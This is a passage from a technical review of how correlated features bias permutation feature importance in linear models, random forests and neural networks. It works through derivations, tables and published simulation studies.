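Real tables often contain groups of related features, such as neighbouring genes or questions from the same survey. The simplest model is a block of $k$ features in which every pair has the same correlation $\rho$. By symmetry, the best linear prediction of one feature is a multiple of the average of the other $k - 1$. That average has variance $(1 + (k-2)\rho)/(k-1)$ and covariance $\rho$ with the feature, so

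$$R_j^2 = \frac{(k-1)\rho^2}{1 + (k-2)\rho}$$

For a pair this is just $\rho^2$. The values for larger blocks are higher:

| $\rho$ | $R_j^2$, pair | $R_j^2$, block of 10 | $R_j^2$, very large block | Average bias, block of 10 relative to pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 3.9 times |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 2.0 times |

The increase is proportionally largest where the correlations are weakest, and $R_j^2$ never exceeds $\rho$ in such a block. Equal positive correlations arise when each feature is the sum of one shared quantity and its own independent noise, and the shared quantity then accounts for a fraction $\rho$ of each feature's variance. Adding features to the block improves the estimate of the shared quantity but doesn't help predict the noise in $x_j$.

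Chamma and colleagues used blocks of this kind in their simulations, with 100 features in ten blocks of ten and $\rho$ set to 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. A setting of $\rho = 0.5$ there corresponds to $R_j = 0.67$. (The bias formula is only a rough guide to their results, since the outcome was nonlinear, the model was a neural network and they had just 300 rows.)

A list of pairwise correlations can therefore understate the risk of false positives in a dataset. Chamma and colleagues also ran a simulation on 671 real features from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and ordinary permutation importance produced no excess of false positives. They attributed this to low correlations, citing a histogram of the pairwise values. They may well be right, but the features' $R_j$ values, found by regressing each feature on all the others, would have been more direct evidence.

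### Near-duplicates

As $R_j$ approaches 1, the average bias grows without limit, because the data hardly determine the feature's weight. Suppose that the $x_2$ of the running example correlates with $x_1$ at $\rho$, and consider the model

$$\hat{y} = (1 - a)\,x_1 + a\,x_2$$

The model $(1-a)x_1 + ax_2$ has an average squared error of $2a^2(1 - \rho)$ beyond the noise, while the score of $x_2$ settles at $2a^2\rho$. The score is therefore $\rho/(1-\rho)$ times the excess error. At $\rho = 0.8$ that ratio is 4, so $a = 0.1$ gives an excess error of 0.004 and a score of 0.016. At $\rho = 0.99$ the ratio is 99, so a model whose accuracy looks fine can still give $x_2$ a large score. With the same excess error of 0.004, $a$ can be about 0.45, and the model $0.55x_1 + 0.45x_2$ gives $x_2$ a score of 0.40 and $x_1$ a score of 0.61.

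Such a model is not unusual. With 300 training rows and noise of variance 1, the standard deviation of $\hat{w}_2$ at $\rho = 0.99$ is 0.41, and the average bias is 0.33.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) argues that when a model uses both features, a redundant feature's score need not fall to zero as it becomes a perfect copy of the other, even though the model could do without it. This is consistent with the calculation above, where the score of $x_2$ rises as $\rho$ approaches 1 for a fixed $a$. For exact duplicates, least squares no longer has a unique solution. If the software divides the weight equally, as ridge regression (which penalises large weights) does, each copy scores 0.5.

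An analyst can look for this ambiguity by examining many good models instead of one. Fisher and colleagues compute the highest and lowest reliance on a feature among all models of a given type whose error is within a chosen margin of a reference model's. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) extends this to all features jointly by plotting each good model as a point whose coordinates are its importance scores. For linear models with uncorrelated features, the points fill an ellipsoid, which makes the trade-offs between features simple to describe. Strong correlation distorts this shape. In the example with $\rho = 0.99$, the models within 0.004 of the best error include the one that uses only $x_1$, where $x_2$ scores 0, and the one where $x_2$ scores 0.40, so there is little reason in the data to prefer either.

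### Masking among useful features

Correlation can also push scores down. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, derived how permutation importance depends on correlation when the features and the outcome are jointly normal. Their target is the importance that the true regression function would give, which is

$$2\,w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j)$$

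This is the square of the formula that Bladen and colleagues derived, and it also allows no false positives. The analysis instead describes how useful features share importance.

Gregorutti and colleagues hold each feature's covariance with the outcome fixed at $\tau$ and vary the correlation $c$ among $p$ features of variance 1. Each true weight is then $\tau/(1 - c + pc)$, and each importance is

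$$2\left(\frac{\tau}{1 - c + pc}\right)^2$$

As $c$ approaches 1, the score of each of ten such features approaches a hundredth of what it would be alone, because each feature carries about a tenth of the weight and the score depends on the square of that weight. In simulated data of this kind, with groups of 2 to 62 features, the average scores from random forests followed the formula closely. Every feature in that experiment was useful, though, so the experiment did not test for false importance.

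Correlation can make permutation importance rank stronger features below weaker ones. In one of the researchers' examples, two features have a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome and correlate with each other at 0.9, while four independent features have a covariance of 0.6 with the outcome. The formula gives 0.27 for each of the two stronger features and 0.72 for each of the four weaker ones. If the analyst drops one of the correlated pair and refits the model, the other's score rises to 0.98 and it ranks first. The researchers therefore recommend recomputing the scores each time the analyst eliminates a feature.

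Negative correlation raises the importance in their set-up, whereas positive correlation lowers it. For two features with $\tau = 0.5$, the importance of each is 0.50 when they are independent, 0.22 when their correlation is 0.5, and 1.39 when it is −0.4.

These results depend on what the comparison keeps constant. Hooker and Mentch kept the true weights fixed, so a correlated feature's covariance with the outcome rises with the correlation, while its importance under the true function stays the same. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeated their design with 2,000 rows. The correlated features' importances stayed close to their values under independence for a linear model and a neural network, but rose for a random forest.

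Masking can be nearly complete in practice. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* describes a random forest that classifies breast tumours with about 97% accuracy on test data, although permutation importance marks none of its features as important. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for seven measurements of wheat kernels, where the forest gave a kernel's compactness an importance of nearly zero. Under the conditional meaning, a score of zero is correct, because compactness is $4\pi$ times the area divided by the square of the perimeter, and the table already includes both. Zhou, Xu and colleagues argue that the score should be somewhat higher, because compactness alone helps to tell the varieties apart.

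Other researchers find that correlated useful features score too high. In the simulations of *TRIP* (2025), a test for detecting biased importance scores, six correlated features scored considerably above their conditional permutation importance, which preserves a feature's relation to the others. The two measures agreed on the independent features. The same score can be too low or too high depending on what it is compared with. Each of the exact duplicates above scores 0.5, which is less than the 2 that a single column with the same information would score, but more than the 0 that either copy adds to the other.

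In a block that mixes causes and null features, the causes lose importance and the null features gain it. Gregorutti and colleagues simulated 100 rows with 800 features in twenty blocks of 40. Each block contained one cause, and the correlation within a block ranged from 0 to 0.95. The random forest's importance scores did not reliably distinguish each cause from the other features in its block.

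## Does more training data remove the bias?

More training data shrinks the bias, and for many models eventually removes it. Chamma and colleagues derived a nonzero limit because they kept the trained model fixed. Reyero Lobo and colleagues proved that a null feature's theoretical score is exactly zero, but they computed that score from the true regression function, which only a perfect model would learn.

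One formula covers both cases. Write $m$ for the true regression function and $X^{\pi}$ for a row after the shuffle. If the outcome is $m(X)$ plus independent noise, a null feature's score on a very large test set is

$$E\left[\left(m(X^{\pi}) - \hat{f}(X^{\pi})\right)^2\right] - E\left[\left(m(X) - \hat{f}(X)\right)^2\right]$$

The permutation importance of a feature with no effect is the model's average squared distance from the truth on shuffled rows, minus the same distance on ordinary rows (0.020 and 0.004 in the running example). Both distances are smaller for a better model and zero for a perfect one.

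For a feature that matters, the score has further terms. Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025), in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*, also define the theoretical score on the true function, and they find that estimates of it are biased when features correlate strongly. Part of that bias is the model's error on a shuffled row multiplied by how much the shuffle changed the true value. Reyero Lobo and colleagues correctly point out that this part is zero for a null feature, because the shuffle does not change the true value, but the difference between the two distances remains. The simulations by Khan and colleagues use up to 50,000 training rows and contain 45 null features, but these are independent of all the others, so shuffling them leaves the distribution of rows unchanged and the two distances are equal. The simulations therefore can't show what happens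 to a null feature that is correlated with a cause.

### How many rows it takes

For a linear model of the right form fitted by least squares, the average bias is inversely proportional to $n_{train}$. How many rows are enough depends on the correlation (here with noise of variance 1):

| Correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Training rows that bring the average bias down to 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 70 |
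| 0.8 | about 360 |
| 0.9 | about 850 |
| 0.99 | about 9,900 |
| 0.999 | about 100,000 |

Reyero Lobo and colleagues treat the false scores from the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$ as an estimation problem caused by the near-perfect correlation between the two features. More data helps when features are near-copies, but an analyst may need far more than the dataset contains. No amount of data would help if the features were exact copies.

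A smaller bias does not necessarily make a significance test safer. A test compares the score with its chance fluctuation, which also shrinks when the model improves. With noise of variance 1 and many shuffles, the fluctuation is $2|\hat{w}_2|/\sqrt{n_{test}}$. The bias is $2\hat{w}_2 m_2$, where $m_2$ is the covariance of $x_2$ with the part of the outcome that the weight on $x_1$ misses. Dividing one by the other cancels $\hat{w}_2$ and leaves a ratio of size $|m_2|\sqrt{n_{test}}$. Since $m_2$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.78/n_{train}}$ in the running example, the ratio is typically about

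$$\sqrt{1.78 \cdot \frac{n_{test}}{n_{train}}}$$

With 80% of the rows for training and 20% for testing, this ratio is 0.67, whether the table has a thousand rows or a million. Collecting more data and keeping the same split shrinks the false score but leaves the test equally misleading. Putting all the new rows into the training set does lower the ratio, but leaves the test set small for its purpose.

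### When does a model stop depending on null features?

For models other than linear ones, the question is whether the fitted model gradually stops responding to null features. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, by the same three researchers as the proof about the theoretical score, turns this into an assumption called asymptotic relevance. Let $\hat{f}_n$ be the model fitted on $n$ rows, and let $g_j(x, s)$ be the row $x$ with the value of feature $j$ replaced by $s$. For a null feature $j$ and any tolerance $\epsilon > 0$, once $n$ is large enough,

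$$\left|\hat{f}_n(x) - \hat{f}_n(g_j(x, s))\right| \le \epsilon$$

In their later paper, the researchers assume only that the average change in the prediction goes to zero. Under either version of the assumption, the score of a null feature also goes to zero, however the analyst scrambles its values, because if changing the feature hardly changes the predictions, shuffling it can hardly raise the error. Whether more data removes the bias therefore depends on whether the learner satisfies the assumption.

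Reyero Lobo and colleagues give a general reason to expect more data to remove the bias. If a model uses a null feature, it predicts better when each prediction is replaced by its average over the values that the feature takes among rows with the same values of the other features. This holds for squared error and any other strictly convex error measure, because the feature has no relation to the outcome among those rows. In the running example, averaging $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ over $x_2$ gives $0.98x_1$, and the excess error drops from 0.004 to 0.0004. A method whose error approaches the lowest possible should therefore end up without the feature.

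They offer this as a reasonable expectation, but it has a gap. The method minimises error on ordinary rows, so a model can come arbitrarily close to the truth on those rows and still respond to the null feature in combinations of values that are rare or absent in the training data.

*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* also cites results for particular learners, and these carry conditions of their own.

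In generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, the coefficients of null features should tend to zero as the training set grows, provided the model has the right form. Suppose that $y = x_1^2 + \text{noise}$ with $x_1$ standard normal, and that the table also contains $x_2 = x_1^2 + e$, where $e$ has variance 1 and is independent of everything else. Given $x_1$, the feature $x_2$ is null. But a linear regression cannot use $x_1$, because $x_1$ is uncorrelated with its own square, so as the training set grows the weights approach 0 for $x_1$ and 2/3 for $x_2$. The permutation importance then approaches zero for $x_1$, the feature that affects $y$, and 2.67 for $x_2$, so more data does not remove the false positive.

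For the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, the condition is representability. Predict the null feature from the real causes with the best linear formula, give each coefficient the sign of that cause's effect on the outcome, and add them up. The total must lie between −1 and 1. Take $y = x_1 + x_2 + \text{noise}$ with independent causes and a null feature $x_3$ that correlates at 0.6 with each. The total is 1.2, so the condition fails. If the lasso minimises half the average squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, then with unlimited data its weights are 0.86, 0.86 and 0.07, and $x_3$ scores 0.024. At a correlation of 0.4 the total is 0.8, and the lasso sets the weight of $x_3$ to exactly zero. (If the penalty shrinks towards zero as the data grow, the weight of $x_3$ does too, with or without the condition.)

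For random forests, the paper relies on *Consistency of random forests* (Scornet, Biau and Vert, 2014) for the claim that trees split with high probability only on features that matter. But that result assumes that the features are distributed uniformly over a cube, which makes them independent. It therefore doesn't cover correlated features, the only ones for which the question is difficult. For kernel methods, such as support vector machines, the paper argues that when the fitted function converges in the method's own function space, it also converges at every point. The argument therefore covers shuffled rows as well as ordinary ones, but only for learners that converge in this strong sense.

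### What the experiments found

Because proofs cover only some cases, *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* also tests the assumption by simulation. The outcome is $y = x_1^2 + \text{noise}$, so $x_2$ is a null feature. Both features are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. In each of 100 repetitions, the researchers fitted several standard models with scikit-learn's default settings on 800 rows and computed permutation importance on another 200.

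For nearly all the models, the scores of $x_2$ were close to zero at every correlation. Only support vector regression and nearest neighbours depended slightly on $x_2$ at very high correlation. A nearest-neighbour model predicts from the training rows that are closest in all the features together, so it can't learn to ignore one of them. In another run with the correlation fixed at 0.6, every model relied less on $x_2$ as the number of rows increased.

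Linear regression and the lasso predicted poorly here, so their low scores for $x_2$ are not evidence for the assumption. With normally distributed features, the best linear model of $x_1^2$ gives both features a weight of zero.

A perfect model would give $x_1$ a score of 4 in this design, so a bias of 0.02 for $x_2$ would look like zero beside it. The simulation is good evidence that common models rank a correlated null feature far below a real cause, even with 800 training rows, but weaker evidence that the null feature's score is small enough to pass a test. The same holds for an experiment in which Reyero Lobo and colleagues added an artificial null feature to the bicycle-rental data, with a correlation of 0.9 to a combination of the real features. They report that permutation importance gave it zero, but they compared normalised scores and did not test them.

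The researchers themselves do not treat the result as a licence to use ordinary shuffling. They describe the fading of null features as an asymptotic property, and for finite samples and real data they recommend conditional sampling, which replaces a feature's values with ones that fit the rest of the row. (That approach has a second safeguard, because it works if either the model or the sampling is accurate.)

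### A penalty that does not fade

Some common methods keep their bias even with unlimited data and a model of the right form. Ridge regression adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the average squared error. Suppose an analyst fits the running example this way, with a fixed $\lambda$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between $x_1$ and $x_2$. As the training set grows, the weights settle at

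$$\hat{w}_1 = \frac{1 + \lambda - \rho^2}{(1+\lambda)^2 - \rho^2}, \qquad \hat{w}_2 = \frac{\lambda\rho}{(1+\lambda)^2 - \rho^2}$$

The weight on the null feature is zero only if $\lambda$ or $\rho$ is zero. In the two-feature case, the limit that Chamma and colleagues derived is $2\hat{w}_2\,\rho\,(1 - \hat{w}_1)$, and inserting these weights gives the score of $x_2$:

$$\frac{2\lambda^2\rho^2(1+\lambda)}{\left((1+\lambda)^2 - \rho^2\right)^2}$$

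For $\lambda = 0.1$ the values are:

| Correlation | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 1.82 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 1.72 | 0.006 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 1.43 | 0.043 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 1.16 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The ridge penalty depends on the squares of the weights, so it is smaller when a given total weight is split between two features than when one feature has it all. At a correlation of 0.9, the true model has weights 1 and 0 and a penalty of 0.1. Weights of 0.725 and 0.225 reduce the penalty to 0.058 and, because the two features are so similar, raise the prediction error by just 0.015. The sum is 0.073, which is less than 0.1, so ridge regression splits the weight. With this $\lambda$, its average bias is 0.11 at any number of rows, while ordinary least squares with noise of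 variance 1 has that much bias when trained on only 77 rows.

In practice, the effect of more data on the bias depends on how the analyst sets the penalty $\lambda$. For small $\lambda$, the score of $x_2$ is roughly proportional to $\lambda^2$, so reducing the penalty to a tenth reduces the bias to about a hundredth. Analysts who choose $\lambda$ by checking predictions on held-out rows will usually pick smaller values as the training set grows, because the weights are less noisy and need less of a penalty. At scikit-learn's default settings, more rows weaken the penalty's influence in ridge regression, which adds the penalty to the total squared error, but not in the lasso, which adds it to the average.

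### What random forests converge to

For random forests there is an exact description of the limit. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, let the training set and the scoring set grow together, and prove that the test-set score in scikit-learn and Breiman's original tree-by-tree score both converge to $E[(m(X) - m(X^{\pi}))^2]$. They then split this limit into three parts, none of which can be negative. The labels here are for convenience:

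- The removal part, $E[\mathrm{Var}(m(X) \mid X_{-j})]$, is the explained variance that a perfect model loses if it has to do without feature $j$.
- The independence part, $E[\mathrm{Var}(m(X^{\pi}) \mid X_{-j})]$, is the same quantity computed as though feature $j$ were independent of the others.
- The shift part, $E[(E[m(X) \mid X_{-j}] - E[m(X^{\pi}) \mid X_{-j}])^2]$, measures how far the shuffle moves the average value of $m$ for given values of the other features.

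When the aim is to find a small set of good predictors, Bénard and colleagues want only the removal part of the score. The shift part is zero if the features are independent and grows with their dependence. They think it has no clear meaning and makes the score misleading whenever features are correlated.

This decomposition does not explain false positives. If feature $j$ is null, $m$ does not depend on it, so $m(X)$ and $m(X^{\pi})$ are the same fixed number once the other features are known. Both variances and the shift are then zero, so all three parts vanish at any correlation. The shift part can distort only the scores of features that matter. Bénard and colleagues say little about this, but they prove that the independence part is zero exactly when the removal part is, and they note that features with no influence drop out when the effects are additive.

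The distortion for useful features can be calculated by hand for two normally distributed features of variance 1. The table gives the parts for $x_1$:

| True function | Correlation | Removal part | Independence part | Shift part | Limit of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| $x_1$ | 0.8 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.64 | 2 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 0.8 | 0.36 | 1 | 1.92 | 3.28 |

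With a linear function, the shift part grows with correlation by exactly as much as the removal part shrinks, so the score does not change. With a product, the shift part grows by more than the removal part shrinks, so the score rises even though $x_1$ has become easier to do without.

Random forests should therefore produce no false positives in the limit, if the theorem's assumptions hold. One of these concerns the features: they must lie in a cube in which every combination of values occurs with a probability density between two positive constants, say $a$ and $b$. This assumption closes the gap between ordinary and shuffled rows. After a shuffle, the density at any point is the density of feature $j$ times that of the other features, which is at most $b^2$. Before the shuffle it was at least $a$. No region therefore receives more than $b^2/a$ times as many shuffled rows as ordinary ones,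 and the model's average squared distance from the truth can grow by no more than that factor. For a null feature this means that

$$\text{score} \le \left(\frac{b^2}{a} - 1\right) \times \text{excess error}$$

When densities are between 0.5 and 2, the score is at most seven times the excess error on unpermuted rows, so it falls to zero as that error does. This bound applies to any kind of model.

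Strongly correlated features often violate the assumption. If $x_2$ never differs from $x_1$ by more than 0.05, the density is zero outside a narrow band, but most shuffled rows land outside it. Two models that agree inside the band and differ outside it have the same error on every real row, so even unlimited data cannot distinguish between them. Bénard and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption the forest and its scores may not converge. Predictions for rows outside the band are extrapolations, which is why *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* rejects unrestricted shuffling altogether.

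The theorem also requires the variation of $m$ within a leaf, the final group of rows from which a tree predicts, to shrink to zero as trees grow deeper. This holds when the features' effects add up, but can fail when they interact, unless the analyst slightly modifies how the trees choose their splits. The number of leaves must also grow much more slowly than the number of rows, so that each leaf averages over many rows. For fully grown trees, Scornet and colleagues needed a further condition to prove that forests approach the true function, and they say they do not know whether it holds. Standard software usually keeps splitting until a leaf has between one and five rows, so the theorem with fewer leaves does not cover the forests that most analysts use.

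## Why do random forests and neural networks rely on irrelevant correlated features?

In a linear model, a null feature gets a false score because training noise leaves errors in the coefficients. Flexible models, such as random forests and neural networks, have an additional problem because they can fit the training rows well and still extrapolate badly to combinations of feature values that those rows do not contain. Shuffling correlated features creates many such combinations. Random forests also usually consider only a random subset of the features at each split, so they may have to use a null feature when the subset leaves out the real cause.

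### Shuffled rows land where there are no data

*Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021) argues that shuffling a feature on held-out data puts too much weight on regions with few or no training rows. The simulation details below come from an earlier version, Hooker and Mentch's 2019 manuscript.

Their simplest experiment has the same structure as the running example. The researchers drew pairs of normal variables with a correlation of 0.9 and converted each value to its percentile (a Gaussian copula), so both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They trained models on 200 such rows and repeated this 100 times.

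On a plot of $x_2$ against $x_1$, the rows form a band along the diagonal and leave two corners empty. Fewer than one row in 10,000 has $x_1$ in its top quarter and $x_2$ in its bottom quarter. After a shuffle, one row in 16 does, and equally many land in the opposite corner. So about 25 of 200 shuffled rows land in corners where the training set almost certainly has no rows.

### What a tree predicts in an empty corner

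A regression tree repeatedly splits the training rows, each time at a threshold of one feature. For a new row, it predicts the average outcome of the training rows in the same leaf. The leaves are rectangles that cover the whole plane, so every point in an empty corner belongs to a leaf whose training rows lie on the diagonal.

A small example shows what this does to the predictions. Suppose there are four training rows with $x_1 = 1, 2, 3, 4$ and outcomes equal to $x_1$, and suppose that $x_2$ differs from $x_1$ by a negligible amount. A tree that halves the rows twice can use either feature for each split. After a shuffle, one row has $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 1$. Its outcome is still 4, but the prediction depends on which features the tree used:

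| Feature in the top split | Feature in the next split | Prediction for the shuffled row |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | 4 |
| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | 3 |
| $x_2$ | $x_1$ | 2 |
| $x_2$ | $x_2$ | 1 |

All four trees predict the original rows perfectly. They differ only away from the diagonal, so the data don't favor any of them. A forest averages many such trees, so its prediction in the corner lies between the outcomes at the two ends of the diagonal and depends on $x_2$.

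How much it depends on $x_2$ is determined by how often the trees split on it. If each split uses $x_2$ with a fixed probability, independently of the others, the scores over the four rows, averaged over all shuffles, are:

| Share of splits on $x_2$ | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.50 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.03 | 0.03 |
| 25% | 1.42 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Every forest in the table has zero error before shuffling, so an analyst could not tell them apart by checking their accuracy. In the formula for a null feature's score, the distance from the truth is zero on ordinary rows, so the whole score comes from the shuffled rows.

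Hooker and Mentch found the same pattern with realistic forests. They averaged the predictions of 100 forests and plotted contour lines of constant prediction. For a perfect model these would be vertical, since only $x_1$ matters. The contours were roughly vertical near the diagonal, but they shifted in the corners, so the prediction there changed with $x_2$ and the importance of $x_2$ rose. Because the shift appeared in an average over 100 forests, it is a systematic error that growing more trees cannot remove.

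(The software settings may have contributed. The R package randomForest by default considers a third of the features at each regression split, and at least one. With two features that means one, drawn at random. If Hooker and Mentch kept this default, about half the splits in their forests were on $x_2$ by design.)

### Neural networks vary where data are missing

Neural networks extrapolate differently. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks with 20 hidden units each on data from the same two-feature design. The standard deviation of the networks' predictions was small along the diagonal and increased greatly away from it. They compare this to fitting a high-degree polynomial, which can follow the data closely but oscillate wildly outside the range of the data.

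A network's dependence on $x_2$ in the corners can therefore change from one fit to the next. The average over many fits may be close to the truth, but the analyst has only one network, and its squared distance from the truth includes the variance across fits. Since this variance is larger on shuffled rows than on ordinary ones, a null feature's score is positive on average.

Averaging several networks should reduce the part of the false score that comes from the random starting weights, but not the part that comes from the training sample. A forest already averages its trees, and the error that remains is mostly shared by all of them.

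Hooker and Mentch also plotted individual predictions as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. Within the range that the data support, the curves for both random forests and neural networks followed the true relation reasonably well. Outside that range, the curves could be very different, with more scatter for the networks and more bias for the forests.

### Measuring how far a forest extrapolates

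The distance between a shuffled row and the training rows in its leaf directly measures extrapolation. *TRIP* averages this distance over the trees and compares it with a baseline. To get the baseline, the analyst adds a column of random numbers to the table before training and shuffles it afterward, which gives the distance for a feature that is independent of all the others. A permutation test then checks whether shuffling a given feature produces a larger distance than shuffling the random column.

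In a simulation with 500 rows, three features correlated with each other at 0.75 and another three at 0.25. Shuffling any of the first three gave much larger distances than the baseline, with p-values around 0.0001, and their permutation importance was well above their conditional permutation importance. For the other three, most p-values were between about 0.3 and 0.75, and the two importance scores were close. So extrapolation and inflated scores appeared together, and both were slight at low correlation.

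Other kinds of dependence can cause this even when the features are uncorrelated. In another simulation, two features were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. Their correlation is zero, but every row lies on a circle, and shuffling one feature moves most rows off it. The scores of both features were again much too high compared with the conditional scores. The test detected the extrapolation, which an analyst looking only at correlations would have missed.

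The distance measure works less well in tables with many features, because all rows are about equally far from each other and one shuffled value hardly changes the distance. With 50 to 150 rows, the test lost its ability to detect dependent features as the number of features rose from 10 to 250. The simulations with 500 rows are evidence that extrapolation inflates scores, but they did not test a correlated feature with no effect. Every feature in them had a real effect except the random column, which is independent of everything.

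### Inflation of real effects

The ten-feature experiment of Hooker and Mentch has the same limitation. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, with coefficients of 1 for $x_1$ through $x_5$, 0 for $x_6$, and 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for $x_7$ through $x_{10}$. Each feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and only $x_1$ and $x_2$ were correlated. The researchers ranked the features by importance and compared this ranking with the ranking by coefficient. The first five features have the same coefficient, so they should rank about equally. With a correlation of 0.9, $x_1$ and $x_2$ ranked above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ in random forests and neural networks, but not in linear models. More training data only partly reduced the effect.

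This is an inflation of real effects and not in itself a false positive, because both correlated features belong in the model.

The experiment is still evidence about how forests work, because the corner argument explains how a null feature takes importance from its partner, but not why both partners gained here. Hooker and Mentch add that the two features reinforce each other along the diagonal. When $x_1$ is high, $x_2$ is usually high too, and both raise the outcome. A split at the midpoint of $x_1$ separates two groups whose average outcomes differ by 0.94, compared with 0.50 for $x_3$ and 0.75 for $x_{10}$, which has the largest coefficient. Trees therefore split on $x_1$ and $x_2$ early and often, and each of these splits captures part of the other feature's effect. Shuffling $x_1$ then changes the predictions by more than the effect of $x_1$ itself.

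*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* ran this design again with 2,000 training rows, 2,000 new rows for scoring, and 50 repetitions. The scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ rose with correlation only in the random forest. This may be because the forest was less accurate. Its average squared error was 0.12, while the linear model and the neural network had errors of about 0.01, which equals the variance of the noise and is about as low as possible. When a model is close to the true function everywhere, including in the corners, its scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ stay near 0.167, the value that the true function would give at any correlation.

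The two studies disagree about neural networks, for which Hooker and Mentch found inflated importance. The most likely reason is a difference in how well the networks fit, which depends on the software and its settings as well as on the data. The true relation here is a plain sum, so a network that has learned it as a plain sum also extrapolates correctly, but this isn't guaranteed with real data.

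On real data, the order of the models can reverse. The same paper used the Boston housing data, 506 districts with 13 features, to predict house values. A linear regression that also included the products of all pairs of features was the most accurate model on test data, explaining about 92% of the variance. Shuffling one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised its squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values is only 84, so after the shuffle the model predicted far worse than if it had always given the average. When the researchers restricted the shuffling so that the new values fitted the rest of the row, the feature's score fell to about 0.7.

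The neural network's scores for two of its main features, access to highways and the tax rate, were also inflated. The forest's scores were the least affected because a forest averages outcomes from the training data. Its predictions can be wrong where there are no training data, but they always stay within the range of the training outcomes. A term that multiplies two features is not limited to that range. A linear model extrapolates safely only if the true relation is linear in the model's terms and the data determine the coefficients well.

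### Null features as stand-ins

Random forests also use null features because the algorithm considers only a random subset of the features at each split and picks the best split among those. The size of the subset is set by a parameter called mtry in the R packages. If the subset includes a null feature but not the real cause it correlates with, the null feature may well give the best split available.

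Strobl and colleagues studied this with the twelve-feature design mentioned earlier. The coefficients are:

| Features | Coefficients | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ | 5, 5, 2, 0 | 0.9 with each other |
| $x_5, x_6, x_7, x_8$ | −5, −5, −2, 0 | none |
| $x_9$ to $x_{12}$ | 0 | none |

Neither $x_4$ nor $x_8$ affects the outcome, and they differ only in that $x_4$ correlates with features that do. A tree chooses its top split without accounting for other features, so the choice depends on each feature's own correlation with the outcome. Nicodemus and colleagues calculated these correlations for the same design. $x_4$ correlates with the outcome at about 0.79, almost as strongly as $x_1$ and $x_2$ at 0.82, and much more strongly than $x_5$ and $x_6$ at −0.36, although $x_5$ and $x_6$ have large effects.

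If the feature with the strongest correlation in the subset always wins, simple counting gives the chance that each feature supplies the top split:

| Features considered per split | $x_1$, $x_2$ (each) | $x_3$ | $x_4$ (null) | $x_5$, $x_6$ (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 23% | 16% | 13% | 8% |
| 8 | 45% | 7% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With three candidate features per split, the null feature $x_4$ is chosen for the top split more often than $x_5$ or $x_6$. When $x_4$ is a candidate, the chance that none of the three features correlated with it is also a candidate is 51% with three candidates per split and 2% with eight.

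The simulations by Strobl and colleagues agree with this order. They used conditional inference forests, which choose the feature for each split by a significance test. When only one feature was available per split, $x_3$ and $x_4$ were chosen for the top split as often as the strongest features. With more candidates, the trees picked them less often than $x_1$ and $x_2$ but more often than $x_5$ and $x_6$. Most of this advantage disappeared when all splits were counted, because lower splits come after others that may already have used the real causes. But $x_4$ still appeared more often than the uncorrelated null feature $x_8$.

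A top split on the stand-in $x_4$ greatly increases the permutation importance of $x_4$. The two halves of the data differ in average outcome by about 17, while the outcome has a standard deviation of about 14. Shuffling $x_4$ sends many rows into the wrong half, where few training rows have similar values of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Later splits on these features can therefore correct only part of the error, and the tree extrapolates.

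Over 500 repetitions, Strobl and colleagues found that the importance scores of all the correlated features were much too high compared with the true coefficients, most of all for small subsets.

### How the subset size changes the result

Nicodemus and colleagues repeated the simulation on a larger scale, with 2,000 rows, 500 repetitions and 5,000 trees per forest. They used both ordinary random forests and conditional inference forests, with 1, 3 or 8 features considered per split.

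With one candidate per split, $x_4$ scored higher than the uncorrelated null features, and $x_3$ scored higher than $x_7$, whose coefficient is equal in size. As the number of candidates rose, the scores of $x_3$ and $x_4$ fell relative to those of the features with large coefficients, most clearly at eight candidates. Both kinds of forest ranked the features in the same order at every setting. Using more candidates therefore makes a null feature's score more accurate, but correlated features with real effects still often scored higher than uncorrelated features with equally strong effects.

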